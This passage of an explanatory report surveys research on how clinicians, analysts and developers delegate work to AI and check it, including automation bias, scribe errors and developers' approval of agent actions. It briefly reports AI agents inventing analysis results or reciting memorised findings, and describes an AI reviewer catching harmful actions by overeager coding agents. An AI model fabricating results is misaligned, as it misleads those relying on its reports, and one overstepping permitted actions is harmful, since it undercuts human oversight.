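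Willingness to rely on AI also depends on how ill the patient is. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them in intensive or emergency care. For a stable patient, 75% would trust AI recommendations, compared with 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill one.

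Yet when the researchers took five of these clinicians through an imaginary case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the clinicians were more sceptical of AI advice on the simple steps than on the complex ones. They saw little use for it in choosing the initial fluids, which follow a protocol, but were more open to it in choosing drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure. Perhaps they already knew how to handle the simple steps, so advice was not worth the interruption. Five people's responses to one imaginary case are not conclusive, and a clinician who gets advice from AI still makes the decision.

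### Agents that organise whole workflows

An AI agent could arrange a patient's discharge, for example by booking the follow-up, sending the referral and updating the record. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about such agents between November 2025 and February 2026. The interviewees were generally more willing to delegate scheduling, documentation and coordination than clinical work that involved uncertainty, risk or professional judgement. They were mostly describing expectations rather than experience.

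The clinicians expected to save time on paperwork but to spend some of it supervising the agent. One physician thought they would have to check everything the system did, so the work would be different but not really less. A nurse worried about never being "fully 'done'", because the agent would keep running after the shift ended. Checking an agent that runs all night has no obvious end, unlike checking a bug fix, which a developer can finish.

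The line between administrative and clinical work is also not always clear. Moving an appointment is an administrative task, but moving the wrong one could delay a cancer diagnosis. One nurse was happy for an agent to coordinate the next steps but wanted to know what it had changed, especially if the change affected the patient.

### Liability as a reason to keep a task

The German physicians expected to remain responsible for whatever an agent did. One said they could not tell a patient, "The AI did it, not me." Nurses made the same point, saying that a patient harmed by an AI's mistake would come to them for help.

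Doctors may keep a task however accurate the AI is because they have to answer for the result, like the developer who would not delegate a final code review. If they make a decision themselves, they can explain their reasoning if something goes wrong. If they delegate it, they have to check the AI's result well enough to defend it, which may take as long as doing the task.

Fear of liability can also make doctors follow AI advice. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, interviewed 20 British clinicians, mostly general practitioners. Three worried about their legal liability if they did not follow an AI's recommendation. Two others thought AI could protect them legally by helping them document the reasons for a decision. A doctor who thinks this way might follow advice they doubt because following it is easier to defend than rejecting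 it.

Some clinicians respond to legal risk by delegating less of the task. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians whose notes faced more legal and billing scrutiny spent more effort correcting AI drafts. Clinicians often either edited the drafts heavily or used AI only for sections they considered reliable.

Clinicians fear taking all the blame for harm involving AI, but there is also a risk that no one will be held responsible. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026) describes a patient who is harmed after following a chatbot's advice. The clinician did not write the advice, the hospital had approved the chatbot for a less risky purpose, and the vendor disclaims liability. The paper proposes that hospitals name a responsible person for each foreseeable failure before anyone uses the system.

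*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party controls. Physicians would answer for their judgement in each case, hospitals for testing and monitoring the system locally, and developers for its design and known limitations. If the law worked this way, doctors would have less reason to do a task themselves just to avoid blame for a faulty system.

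### Trusting advice that looks familiar

Cooper and colleagues asked their interviewees to imagine an AI tool that recommends treatments for people with several long-term conditions. Most considered the case of Janet, a patient with depression and several physical illnesses who needs an antidepressant. Eleven of the 20 clinicians would be comfortable trusting the tool if it suggested a familiar treatment in line with usual practice. Others were wary, especially of unfamiliar suggestions. One GP would not double-check the tool because that would defeat its purpose, but a trainee would check it, partly to avoid becoming lazy.

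Comparing a suggestion with usual practice takes seconds and should catch absurd advice, but the check is weaker if wrong suggestions often match usual practice too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides a rough measure of how often they do. Thirteen Spanish family doctors carried out 260 simulated consultations on deliberately difficult cases. The AI produced suggestions every time, but the doctors saw them only in some consultations. When a hidden suggestion was wrong, the doctor's own first diagnosis matched it 38.8% of the time. The same symptoms can mislead a doctor and an AI, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

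Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and 80% of its correct suggestions and 39% of its wrong ones look familiar to a doctor. Then 11% of the familiar suggestions will be wrong. That is better than the overall error rate of 20%, but still too high for the doctor to skip further checks on anything serious. The doctor would also be inclined to reject the unfamiliar suggestions, though 57% of them will be right.

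Advice that a doctor accepts only when they would have done the same anyway can't improve the decision, so the rule can lose much of the benefit of asking. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians who had the model may have rejected correct but unfamiliar answers or asked it poor questions.

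Familiarity is a particularly weak guide for patients like Janet. One GP pointed out that sertraline, a common antidepressant, can increase the risk of bleeding in someone who takes aspirin. A clinician who asks only whether sertraline is a usual treatment for depression could miss this. Most clinical guidelines cover one condition at a time, and 13 of the 20 interviewees said they often had to go beyond those guidelines for patients with several conditions.

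An AI's suggestion can also seem familiar or obvious only because the physician has just read it. Pan and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation may anchor a physician's thinking. Physicians can reduce this risk by writing down their own diagnosis before they look at the AI's.

### What clinicians say about checking and what the logs show

The German interviewees expected to check an agent's work closely. Clinicians who already use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, also report checking a lot. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, a recurring complaint was that the notes needed substantial editing and proofreading, which sometimes cancelled out the time saved.

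Logs from another health system show that the amount of editing varies widely. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who produced 7,545 notes with a scribe in July and August 2024. Editing data were available for 960 notes. The physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

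A physician may have read an unedited note carefully and found nothing to change. The physicians found no problems in 68% of the 356 drafts they rated, which suggests that many notes need no editing. Proofreading also takes time that the log does not record. The figures are therefore consistent with what clinicians say, but do not confirm it.

Careful reading matters because 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physicians thought could seriously harm the patient if left uncorrected. One draft said to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. If physicians catch 90% of such errors, about one signed note in 190 will still contain one, and if they catch half, about one in 38 will. Edit logs do not record missed errors, so they cannot show which figure is closer to the true rate.

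When clinicians edit AI-drafted notes, they mostly correct clinical facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Of the edits, 40% involved tests, procedures and other orders, 30% involved symptoms and 27% involved medicines. Changes to tone or expressed certainty were much rarer. These clinicians were evidently reading for content, but the sample excluded unedited notes.

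Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because nothing on the page is wrong. They were the most common error at Davis, affecting 18% of the rated drafts. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 notes, clinicians added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of none. Some of the additions may have been things that nobody said aloud. A doctor who was at the consultation can at least check the note against what they remember.

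Human review can remove most serious errors, but it takes time. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing and would be strongly tempted to skim.

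Clinicians seem more reluctant to rely on AI-drafted messages to patients than on AI-drafted notes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Many felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations in which the drafts often missed clinical context and could add to the editing work. Unlike a note, which usually records a judgement the doctor has already made, a reply may require a new one, and the patient may act on it at once.

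### How often doctors follow wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

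Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the cases with flawed recommendations, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether these physicians would have done better on their own. The errors were also in diagnostic advice, and doctors might be more careful when reading a draft they have to sign.

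Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A 30% error rate straight after a perfect start is artificial, but a reliable system could also make people less vigilant. One of the German nurses worried that people would stop questioning an AI "because it usually works".

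Clinicians often ask for explanations as a safeguard. Nine of the 20 British interviewees would have more confidence in a recommendation that came with its reasons, and 79% of the Emory clinicians agreed that understanding an AI's output increased their trust. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce overreliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

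Other trials are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI system's responses, but when they worked with the system they usually identified these and made fewer errors overall. In the Spanish simulation, seeing the AI's suggestions raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's top three diagnoses was correct from 62.3% to 74.6%. Doctors matched a wrong suggestion 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% when they could not, though this difference could be due to chance. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the system, and the unaided doctors were not allowed to look anything up. Even so, AI may well improve a doctor's average accuracy while making some mistakes more likely.

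### Sorting tasks into four tiers

Pan and colleagues propose that hospitals decide in advance what to delegate by setting an "automation scope of practice". In health care, "scope of practice" usually means the procedures that a professional such as a nurse or pharmacist may perform. A hospital would split each workflow into tasks and sort them by clinical risk, time pressure, the need for a physician's judgement and how easily someone can verify the result.

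| Tier | What the AI may do | Examples | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: not delegable | Offer information or options | Final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing, withholding urgent care | A physician decides and formally confirms the decision |
| 1: assistive | Draft or summarise | Clinical notes, summaries of test results | A clinician checks for errors and omissions |
| 2: supervised analysis | Suggest or flag | Possible diagnoses, drug interactions | A clinician reasons independently, then accepts, changes or rejects the output |
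| 3: conditionally delegated | Carry out set steps | Follow-up scheduling, sorting stable outpatient referrals | The hospital sets the rules and monitors results, and clinicians handle exceptions |

The AI has the most autonomy in tier 3 and none in tier 0. A task moves to a more restrictive tier when, for example, the patient is unstable, information is missing or an error would be hard to reverse. Possible bias against a group of patients can also trigger a closer review.

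Suppose a patient writes that they have felt dizzy since starting a new blood-pressure tablet and asks whether to keep taking it. An AI drafts a reply saying that dizziness is common and should pass, and that the patient should continue. Summarising the patient's record for this reply belongs in tier 1, flagging a possible side effect belongs in tier 2, and booking a blood-pressure check could fall under tier 3. Whether to continue the tablet is a treatment decision, which belongs in tier 0, so the clinician has to make it personally, preferably before reading the draft. Proofreading the draft is not enough, because the patient may act on the reply within minutes.

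Suppose a GP refers a patient with long-standing back pain to a hospital clinic. Under tier 3, an AI could follow a protocol to place the referral in the routine queue. If the letter also mentions new leg weakness and loss of bladder control, which can signal an emergency, the case must go to a clinician. Leaving it in the queue would amount to withholding urgent care, which is a tier 0 decision.

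A referral with warning signs doesn't belong in tier 3, but no one will know that unless the AI recognises them. If it misses them, the referral looks like any other routine case, and a clinician may never read it. Mourão and Juliasse are stricter about a chatbot that assesses patients when they first seek help. They class it as high-risk and require a clinician to confirm every decision about urgency. The GP's referral is safer because a doctor has already seen the patient, but the hospital should still have clinicians read a random sample of the routine queue.

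Tier 1 has a similar weakness. Pan and colleagues describe its tasks as easy to verify, and they include summaries of a patient's medication history among them. But one of their examples of AI error is a fluent summary that omits a recent change of medication. A doctor who asked for the summary because they had not read the record would be unlikely to notice the omission.

### Whether human review can make up for thin evidence

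Nobody has yet tested the proposed scheme, and much of it relies on clinicians catching the AI's mistakes. Mourão and Juliasse argue that it is unsafe to assume they will. They cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, of which only 1,048 used real patient data and 19 were prospective randomised trials. Hospitals often treat human review as a substitute for the missing evidence, but reviewers may be rushed, fall into a routine or trust a confident answer too much.

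In one study cited as evidence that adding a human can fail, language models alone identified the right medical condition 94.9% of the time, while people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. Those people were members of the public, so the study is weak evidence about doctors. The trials with Pakistani physicians and radiologists support the argument better. The research on cardiologists and speech recognition shows that human review can also work well, so a hospital has to find out how well it works for its own staff and software.

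Under the standard of "earned delegation", a hospital would need evidence in proportion to the risk, reviewers with enough time and authority to reject the AI's output, and named people responsible for failures. Strength in one would not make up for weakness in another. Before using a triage chatbot, for example, the hospital would run it in the background on local patients and count how often it underestimated how urgent a case was.

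Once the system was in use, the hospital would track how long clinicians spent reviewing its output and how often they overruled it. If they came to agree with it almost every time, the AI might have improved, or they might have stopped checking its output. The hospital could find out which by having other clinicians assess some of the same cases without seeing the AI's answer.

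## How analysts decide what to hand to AI

Analysts produce judgements that other people act on. A security analyst decides whether an alert is a real attack, a data analyst explains why sales fell, and a financial analyst forecasts a company's earnings. Like developers, analysts can ask how easily they could check an AI's work and how much damage a mistake would do, but these questions are harder for analysts to answer than for developers.

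A faulty program may crash, but a report that blames the wrong cause for falling sales looks just like one that blames the right cause. The harm comes later, when someone else makes a decision based on the report, and people may never trace it back. Withdrawing the report is quick but does not undo the decision. An analyst can also test whether a query adds up the sales correctly, but not whether a competitor's discount made them fall.

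There is much less evidence about analysts than about developers. Researchers have planted errors in code and counted how many people fixed them, but most studies of analysts describe what analysts do or say and don't measure how often they catch mistakes. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) lists six earlier studies of how security staff use or view AI. Only two covered generative AI, each at a single organisation.

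### What security analysts ask an AI

One of those two studies, *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), used logs from a security operations centre, a team that monitors computer systems for attacks. The researchers analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In 31% of the queries, analysts wanted help with computer commands, usually to find out what a command did. Another 22% concerned writing or editing text, such as incident descriptions, and 11% concerned code and scripts.

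Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of the queries. Typically, an analyst asked what an unfamiliar command did and then decided whether an attacker had run it. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts wanted evidence and preferred to make the decision themselves, much as clinicians keep the final diagnosis.

Other explanations are possible. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. Its verdicts would often have been guesses because it lacked data on who had run a command and whether that was normal. The analysts were also volunteers, and 34 of the 45 used the tool only lightly. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that worked on the study, plans a follow-up comparing two years of logs with analysts' own accounts.

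Analysts may also have received verdicts without asking for them. GPT-4's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. An analyst who reads that a command is trying to log in without a password already has a strong hint. The 4% figure counts only explicit requests for a verdict, so it doesn't measure how much the AI influenced analysts' own verdicts.

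Online discussions suggest a similar division of labour. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 892 Reddit posts about AI in security work from December 2022 to September 2025. People mostly described using AI to support their decisions, and rarely described letting it handle an attack from start to finish. They tended to discuss general tools like ChatGPT for work they could easily control and check, and specialised security products for more autonomous work. The researchers could not verify the posters' jobs.

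### False alarms and missed attacks

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 security staff at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees thought AI was useful and practical for writing reports and summarising news about threats, but most did not trust it to detect or analyse attacks. One reason was that it lacked context. A manager described an AI that kept flagging the nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft.

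The interviewees worried most about missed attacks. An analyst can investigate and dismiss a false alarm, but if the AI wrongly calls an attack harmless, the alert may be closed and nobody will look at it again. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally. If 10 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, an AI that called every alert harmless would be 99% accurate but miss all 10 attacks.

Most interviewees therefore wanted AI to err towards false alarms. Suppose it flags nine of the ten attacks and 20% of the 990 harmless alerts. Analysts then have 207 alerts to review instead of 1,000, but they miss the attack that AI didn't flag, even if they judge every alert they review correctly. And 96% of those 207 alerts are false alarms, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

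How easily an action can be undone is a more useful guide when a verdict leads directly to that action. One analyst was willing to let AI lock accounts, because an administrator could undo a mistaken lock the next day and waiting might be more dangerous. The locked-out employee would also probably complain, which would reveal the mistake. Another analyst thought automated responses were too risky. Both may be right about different actions, since wrongly disconnecting a critical server could disrupt the whole business.

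Some interviewees admitted they did not always check the AI's output. One manager said that when the AI works well, people skip a review because it is easier, then skip the next one, and this becomes a habit. Others blamed time pressure and tiredness, or said analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI.

Even a routine report involves judgement about what to include. In a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, cited in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with AI could save effort and were easier to read.

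### Checking the procedure and checking the data

Data analysts can check an AI's procedure (what it did) or its data (whether the numbers make sense). In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 employees of a software company do both. The employees reviewed analyses by Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that writes and runs code to answer questions about data. Of the 52 reviews, 39 were of analyses that contained an error.

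In 41 of the 52 reviews, participants started with the procedure by reading the AI's explanation or code. This could reveal a step that was missing or out of order. Once they suspected a problem, they often turned to the data. For example, the AI listed the top-rated Nivea products but left out those sold as Nivea Men. The code did what the explanation described, so the omission was easier to see in the original table.

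Two participants accepted wrong answers partly because they relied on the AI's explanation. One was reviewing a count of items that customers had bought in November and returned. The AI had counted every unit returned, but the question was about the number of different products. The participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out the expected answer, so it matched the AI's wrong one. It would have been better to count the products in the original table before reading the explanation.

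These participants knew there might be mistakes, and they were working with unfamiliar data. Gu and colleagues aimed to describe how people check rather than measure how often they succeed. The AI used in the study is also now old.

Some errors are easier to find by checking the procedure. In early trials for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), some AI agents asked to analyse a dataset wrote confident reports with invented results. Others repeated published findings they had learned in training instead of analysing the data. Such findings could look plausible, so the researchers had another AI compare each report with the code's actual output.

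Knowing the data well helps analysts check AI's work, but evidence of whether that work is correct may still be hard to get. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten biologists using Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own tissue images. A common task is marking cell boundaries. There is no answer key, so biologists lay the boundaries over the image to see whether the lines follow the visible cells.

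All ten participants inspected images to check the agent's work, but eight had trouble following what it was doing. The agent produced still pictures, and four participants opened their data or results in a separate viewer where they could zoom in and compare. One didn't get a working view until 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. The participants were scientists, but a business analyst could also spend longer getting the evidence for a check than looking at it.

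### Delegating the query, the chart or the conclusion

Suppose the online shop in the delivery-date example wants to know whether late deliveries cause customers to return their orders. If so, it will pay for a faster courier. An analyst could delegate the query that counts the returns, the chart that compares late and punctual orders, or the conclusion. The full figures are:

| Product | Late orders | Late orders returned | Punctual orders | Punctual orders returned |
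|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 1,600 | 320 (20%) | 3,200 | 640 (20%) |
| Other goods | 400 | 20 (5%) | 4,800 | 240 (5%) |
| **All** | **2,000** | **340 (17%)** | **8,000** | **880 (11%)** |

Customers return late orders more often overall, but lateness makes no difference within either kind of product. Clothing is simply more likely to arrive late and more likely to come back. The AI could make a mistake at any of the three stages:

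| Delegated part | Possible error | Where it would surface |
|---|---|---|
| Query | It counts returned items instead of returned orders | The total does not match the shop's record of refunded orders |
| Chart | The vertical axis starts at 10%, so the bar for late orders is seven times as tall as the other | A reader looks at the numbers on the axis |
| Conclusion | It blames late delivery for the extra returns | Possibly nowhere, unless somebody compares similar products or tests the faster courier on some orders |

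If the shop pays for the courier, returns may fall anyway because the season changes, which would make the decision look right. The error in the conclusion is therefore the hardest to notice, and it is also the most directly expensive. This is a good reason for analysts to delegate the query and the chart but draw the conclusion themselves.

Analysts benefit from drawing the conclusion themselves only if they have the right evidence. If the AI's query returned just the bottom row of the first table, the analyst could easily blame late delivery without any help from AI. So the analyst also has to decide what evidence to ask for, including, in this case, a breakdown by product. A security analyst who asks only what a command does has the same problem, because they won't learn that the command also ran on 40 other computers.

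Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's is sensible but does not guarantee an independent judgment. Hugie and colleagues cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The experts gave more weight to wrong AI estimates when these agreed with their own initial errors.

### Convincing wrong answers

In the best-known experiment on AI and analytical work, from 2023, consultants at Boston Consulting Group did 18 realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average and worked 25.1% faster, and the quality of their work was more than 40% higher. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, compared with 17% for the others.

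The researchers also chose one problem that they expected AI to get wrong. Of the consultants without AI, 84% solved it, compared with 60–70% of those with AI. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in One Useful Thing that the problem was hard to design because AI was already so capable. They had to exploit its blind spots to get a wrong but convincing answer.

The experiment shows that skilled people can accept a bad AI answer to a problem they could probably have solved alone, but it does not show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. No one seems to have directly replicated it with newer models. Those models may well solve the original problem, so a fair repeat would need a new problem that they get wrong.

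Confidence in AI may explain part of this. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People with more confidence in AI tended to think less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills tended to think more critically about it, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025).

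Less effort can be appropriate, since an AI that is reliable at a task needs less checking. The survey relied on people's own accounts and does not show whether their confidence was justified or whether it caused them to think less critically. But experiments on calibration suggest that such confidence is often misplaced, and an analyst who wrongly trusts a conclusion may never discover the error.

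### When AI finds more than an analyst can use

Financial analysts find out whether their forecasts were right when companies announce their earnings. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) used this to study what happened after the data provider FactSet added an AI research tool in December 2023. They examined 46,853 pairings of a report with a company it covered, from January 2022 to October 2024.

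After the change, reports that cited FactSet used 26% more sources than would otherwise be expected, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis. They were also more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement. But their forecasts became less accurate on average, relative to other analysts' forecasts for the same company.

The decline was concentrated among analysts with complex portfolios, small teams or several forecasts to revise on the same day. A machine-learning model given the same information did not become less accurate, so Xue and colleagues conclude that busy analysts could not process all of the information, not that it was worse. They could see only which reports cited FactSet, not who had used its AI, so other differences between analysts might explain some of the effect, though reports that cited rival data providers showed no similar change.

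These findings complicate the advice to have AI gather the evidence and leave the judgment to the analyst, because each extra source takes time to read and weigh. Delegating the judgment too was not clearly better in early 2026. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), from JPMorgan's AI research group, found that professionals still wrote better investment research than the best AI research agents, though models have improved since. Xue and colleagues instead recommend that firms limit how many companies an analyst covers at once, and that AI tools rank their findings and reconcile conflicting ones rather than just return more.

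## How people grant autonomy and approve actions in practice

Developers have sensible rules about which agent actions to allow, but they apply them unevenly. Many review an agent's code carefully and then approve its commands after a quick glance.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about approval requests and then surveyed 115. The 107 who answered the questions about permissions mostly endorsed cautious rules:

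| Stated rule | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More comfortable with read-only access | 98% |
| More likely to allow an action in an isolated environment | 82% |
| More likely to allow access with clear limits | 81% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 77% |
| Less likely to allow an agent to delete files | 69% |
| Less likely to allow an action that does not fit the task | 67% |
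| Never allow access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Never allow full administrative control of the computer | 56% |

Most of these rules are about how much damage an action could do or whether it can be undone. One interviewee preferred to do any justified deletion themselves and kept backups in case of a mistake.

The same respondents were less strict about reading the requests. Only 48% said they read them carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought careful reading defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

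A developer can skim most requests and still be strict about deletions, but only if they notice which requests include one. A long command might copy some files, compress them and, at the very end, delete the originals.

### Whether autonomy depends on the task or the developer

If developers followed their rules closely, they would probably give agents much more autonomy in some kinds of work than in others. To test this, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The team, led from North Carolina State University, asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work).

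Respondents gave a rating of 4 or 5 most often for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least often for security and compliance (39%) and planning (34%). But opinions differed widely within each activity. Some respondents (12%) still supervised the agent closely on testing, and 13% let it work independently on planning.

To compare the two kinds of difference, the researchers treated each rating as a sum:

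rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder

Suppose the overall average is 3, one developer usually gives a point more than that, and testing usually gets 0.2 points more than other activities. The model would then expect this developer to rate testing at 4.2. If they choose 5, the remainder is 0.8. The researchers estimated how much each part varied across all the ratings, using variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

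| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between developers | 27.6% | 22.7–32.7% |
| Differences between activities | 2.1% | 0.4–4.8% |
| Remainder | 70.3% | |

A second model, which did not assume equal steps on the five-point scale, gave almost the same result. The 13-fold difference in variance exaggerates the contrast because variance uses squared distances. In points on the rating scale, the typical difference between developers was about 3.6 times the typical difference between activities.

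The remainder is large because it combines several sources of variation that the survey cannot separate. One developer may trust an agent with tests but not documentation, while another does the opposite. Stakes also vary within an activity, since "testing" covers both a throwaway script and a test that uses a live database. The same person might also give a slightly different rating on another day.

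The 2.1% means that knowing the kind of activity is little help in predicting how much autonomy a developer will grant. Developers may still consider the task, since someone who judged every job by its stakes might give testing and planning the same average rating. Some of the 27.6% may come from people using the scale differently, with one person's 4 meaning the same as another's 3.

The Microsoft survey of 448 developers also found large differences between people. Choudhuri and colleagues used the kind of task, the developer's attitude to it, and personal traits such as experience to predict how much autonomy each developer would accept. These factors explained about 7% of the variation. Adding each respondent's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy raised this to 49%, so most of the predictable variation came from differences between people that the researchers had not measured.

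Developers with more experience of AI and those more comfortable with risk accepted more autonomy from AI, while years of software experience and enthusiasm for technology made no clear difference. One developer with the lowest tolerance for risk wanted to be personally confident that technical work was correct, and rarely was when relying heavily on AI.

The kind of task made a clearer difference at Microsoft than in the North Carolina State survey. Compared with ordinary development, the odds of accepting more AI autonomy were 58% lower for design and planning, and 67% lower for a group of tasks that included mentoring and communication. They were 67% higher for testing, code review and security.

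The Microsoft survey covered more varied work and asked what developers would accept, while the later one asked what they actually granted. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice than in principle. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the surveys also used different scales and almost certainly took place a year apart.

### Careful code review and careless approval

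Approving an action requires a different judgement from reviewing code. The developer has to predict what the action will do, often in the middle of other work, and its effects may never appear in the code. In code review, the change already exists and the developer can look at it again.

Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review. The table shows how many did so often for at least one type:

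| Group | Often approved at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 64% |
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 61% |
| Other developers | 67% |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents | 70% |
| Knew of none | 43% |

The difference between careful code reviewers and other developers could easily be due to chance. But developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in the code, seemed less likely to wave through four of the more dangerous types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems.

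The 61% includes anyone who often approved even one type of request without close review, so it is less alarming than it looks. A developer who let an agent search the web freely but read every deletion request would count. Developers most often skipped close review for internet access and connected tools (36%), but 21% did so for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files, which is harder to defend.

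Surprisingly, people who knew of incidents were less careful. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and get tired of reviewing so many requests. The researchers therefore adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had been recruited. The odds of approving without close review were still 2.8 times as high among people who knew of an incident. The adjustment may not fully account for how many requests each person handled. Some incidents, such as agents writing passwords into code, also had little to do with approvals.

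The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported approving actions without close review more often for six of the seven types. Across the whole sample, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions less carefully. They did not use more safeguards, though stronger safeguards elsewhere might make approval without close review reasonable.

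These findings rely on people describing their own habits accurately. The researchers discarded many suspicious responses, including 251 completed implausibly fast. The main results were in the same direction for people recruited through social media and those recruited through Prolific, a paid survey platform, although the finding about incidents was less certain in the social media group.

### What usage records add

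In the study that found few irreversible actions, Anthropic also examined how people supervised Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work Claude does from when a user sends a message until it stops.

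These figures may partly reflect who becomes an experienced user. The auto-approve analysis covered people who had signed up within the previous five months, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users might have preferred auto-approve from the start.

Records from other companies are scarcer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how OpenAI's staff use its coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but an AI reviewer examined them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven.

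A reviewer that examines every request can therefore still approve 99% of them. In OpenAI's constructed tests, the reviewer caught about 90% of harmful actions by overeager agents. But most requests appear to be harmless, and an attentive person would approve nearly all of them too.

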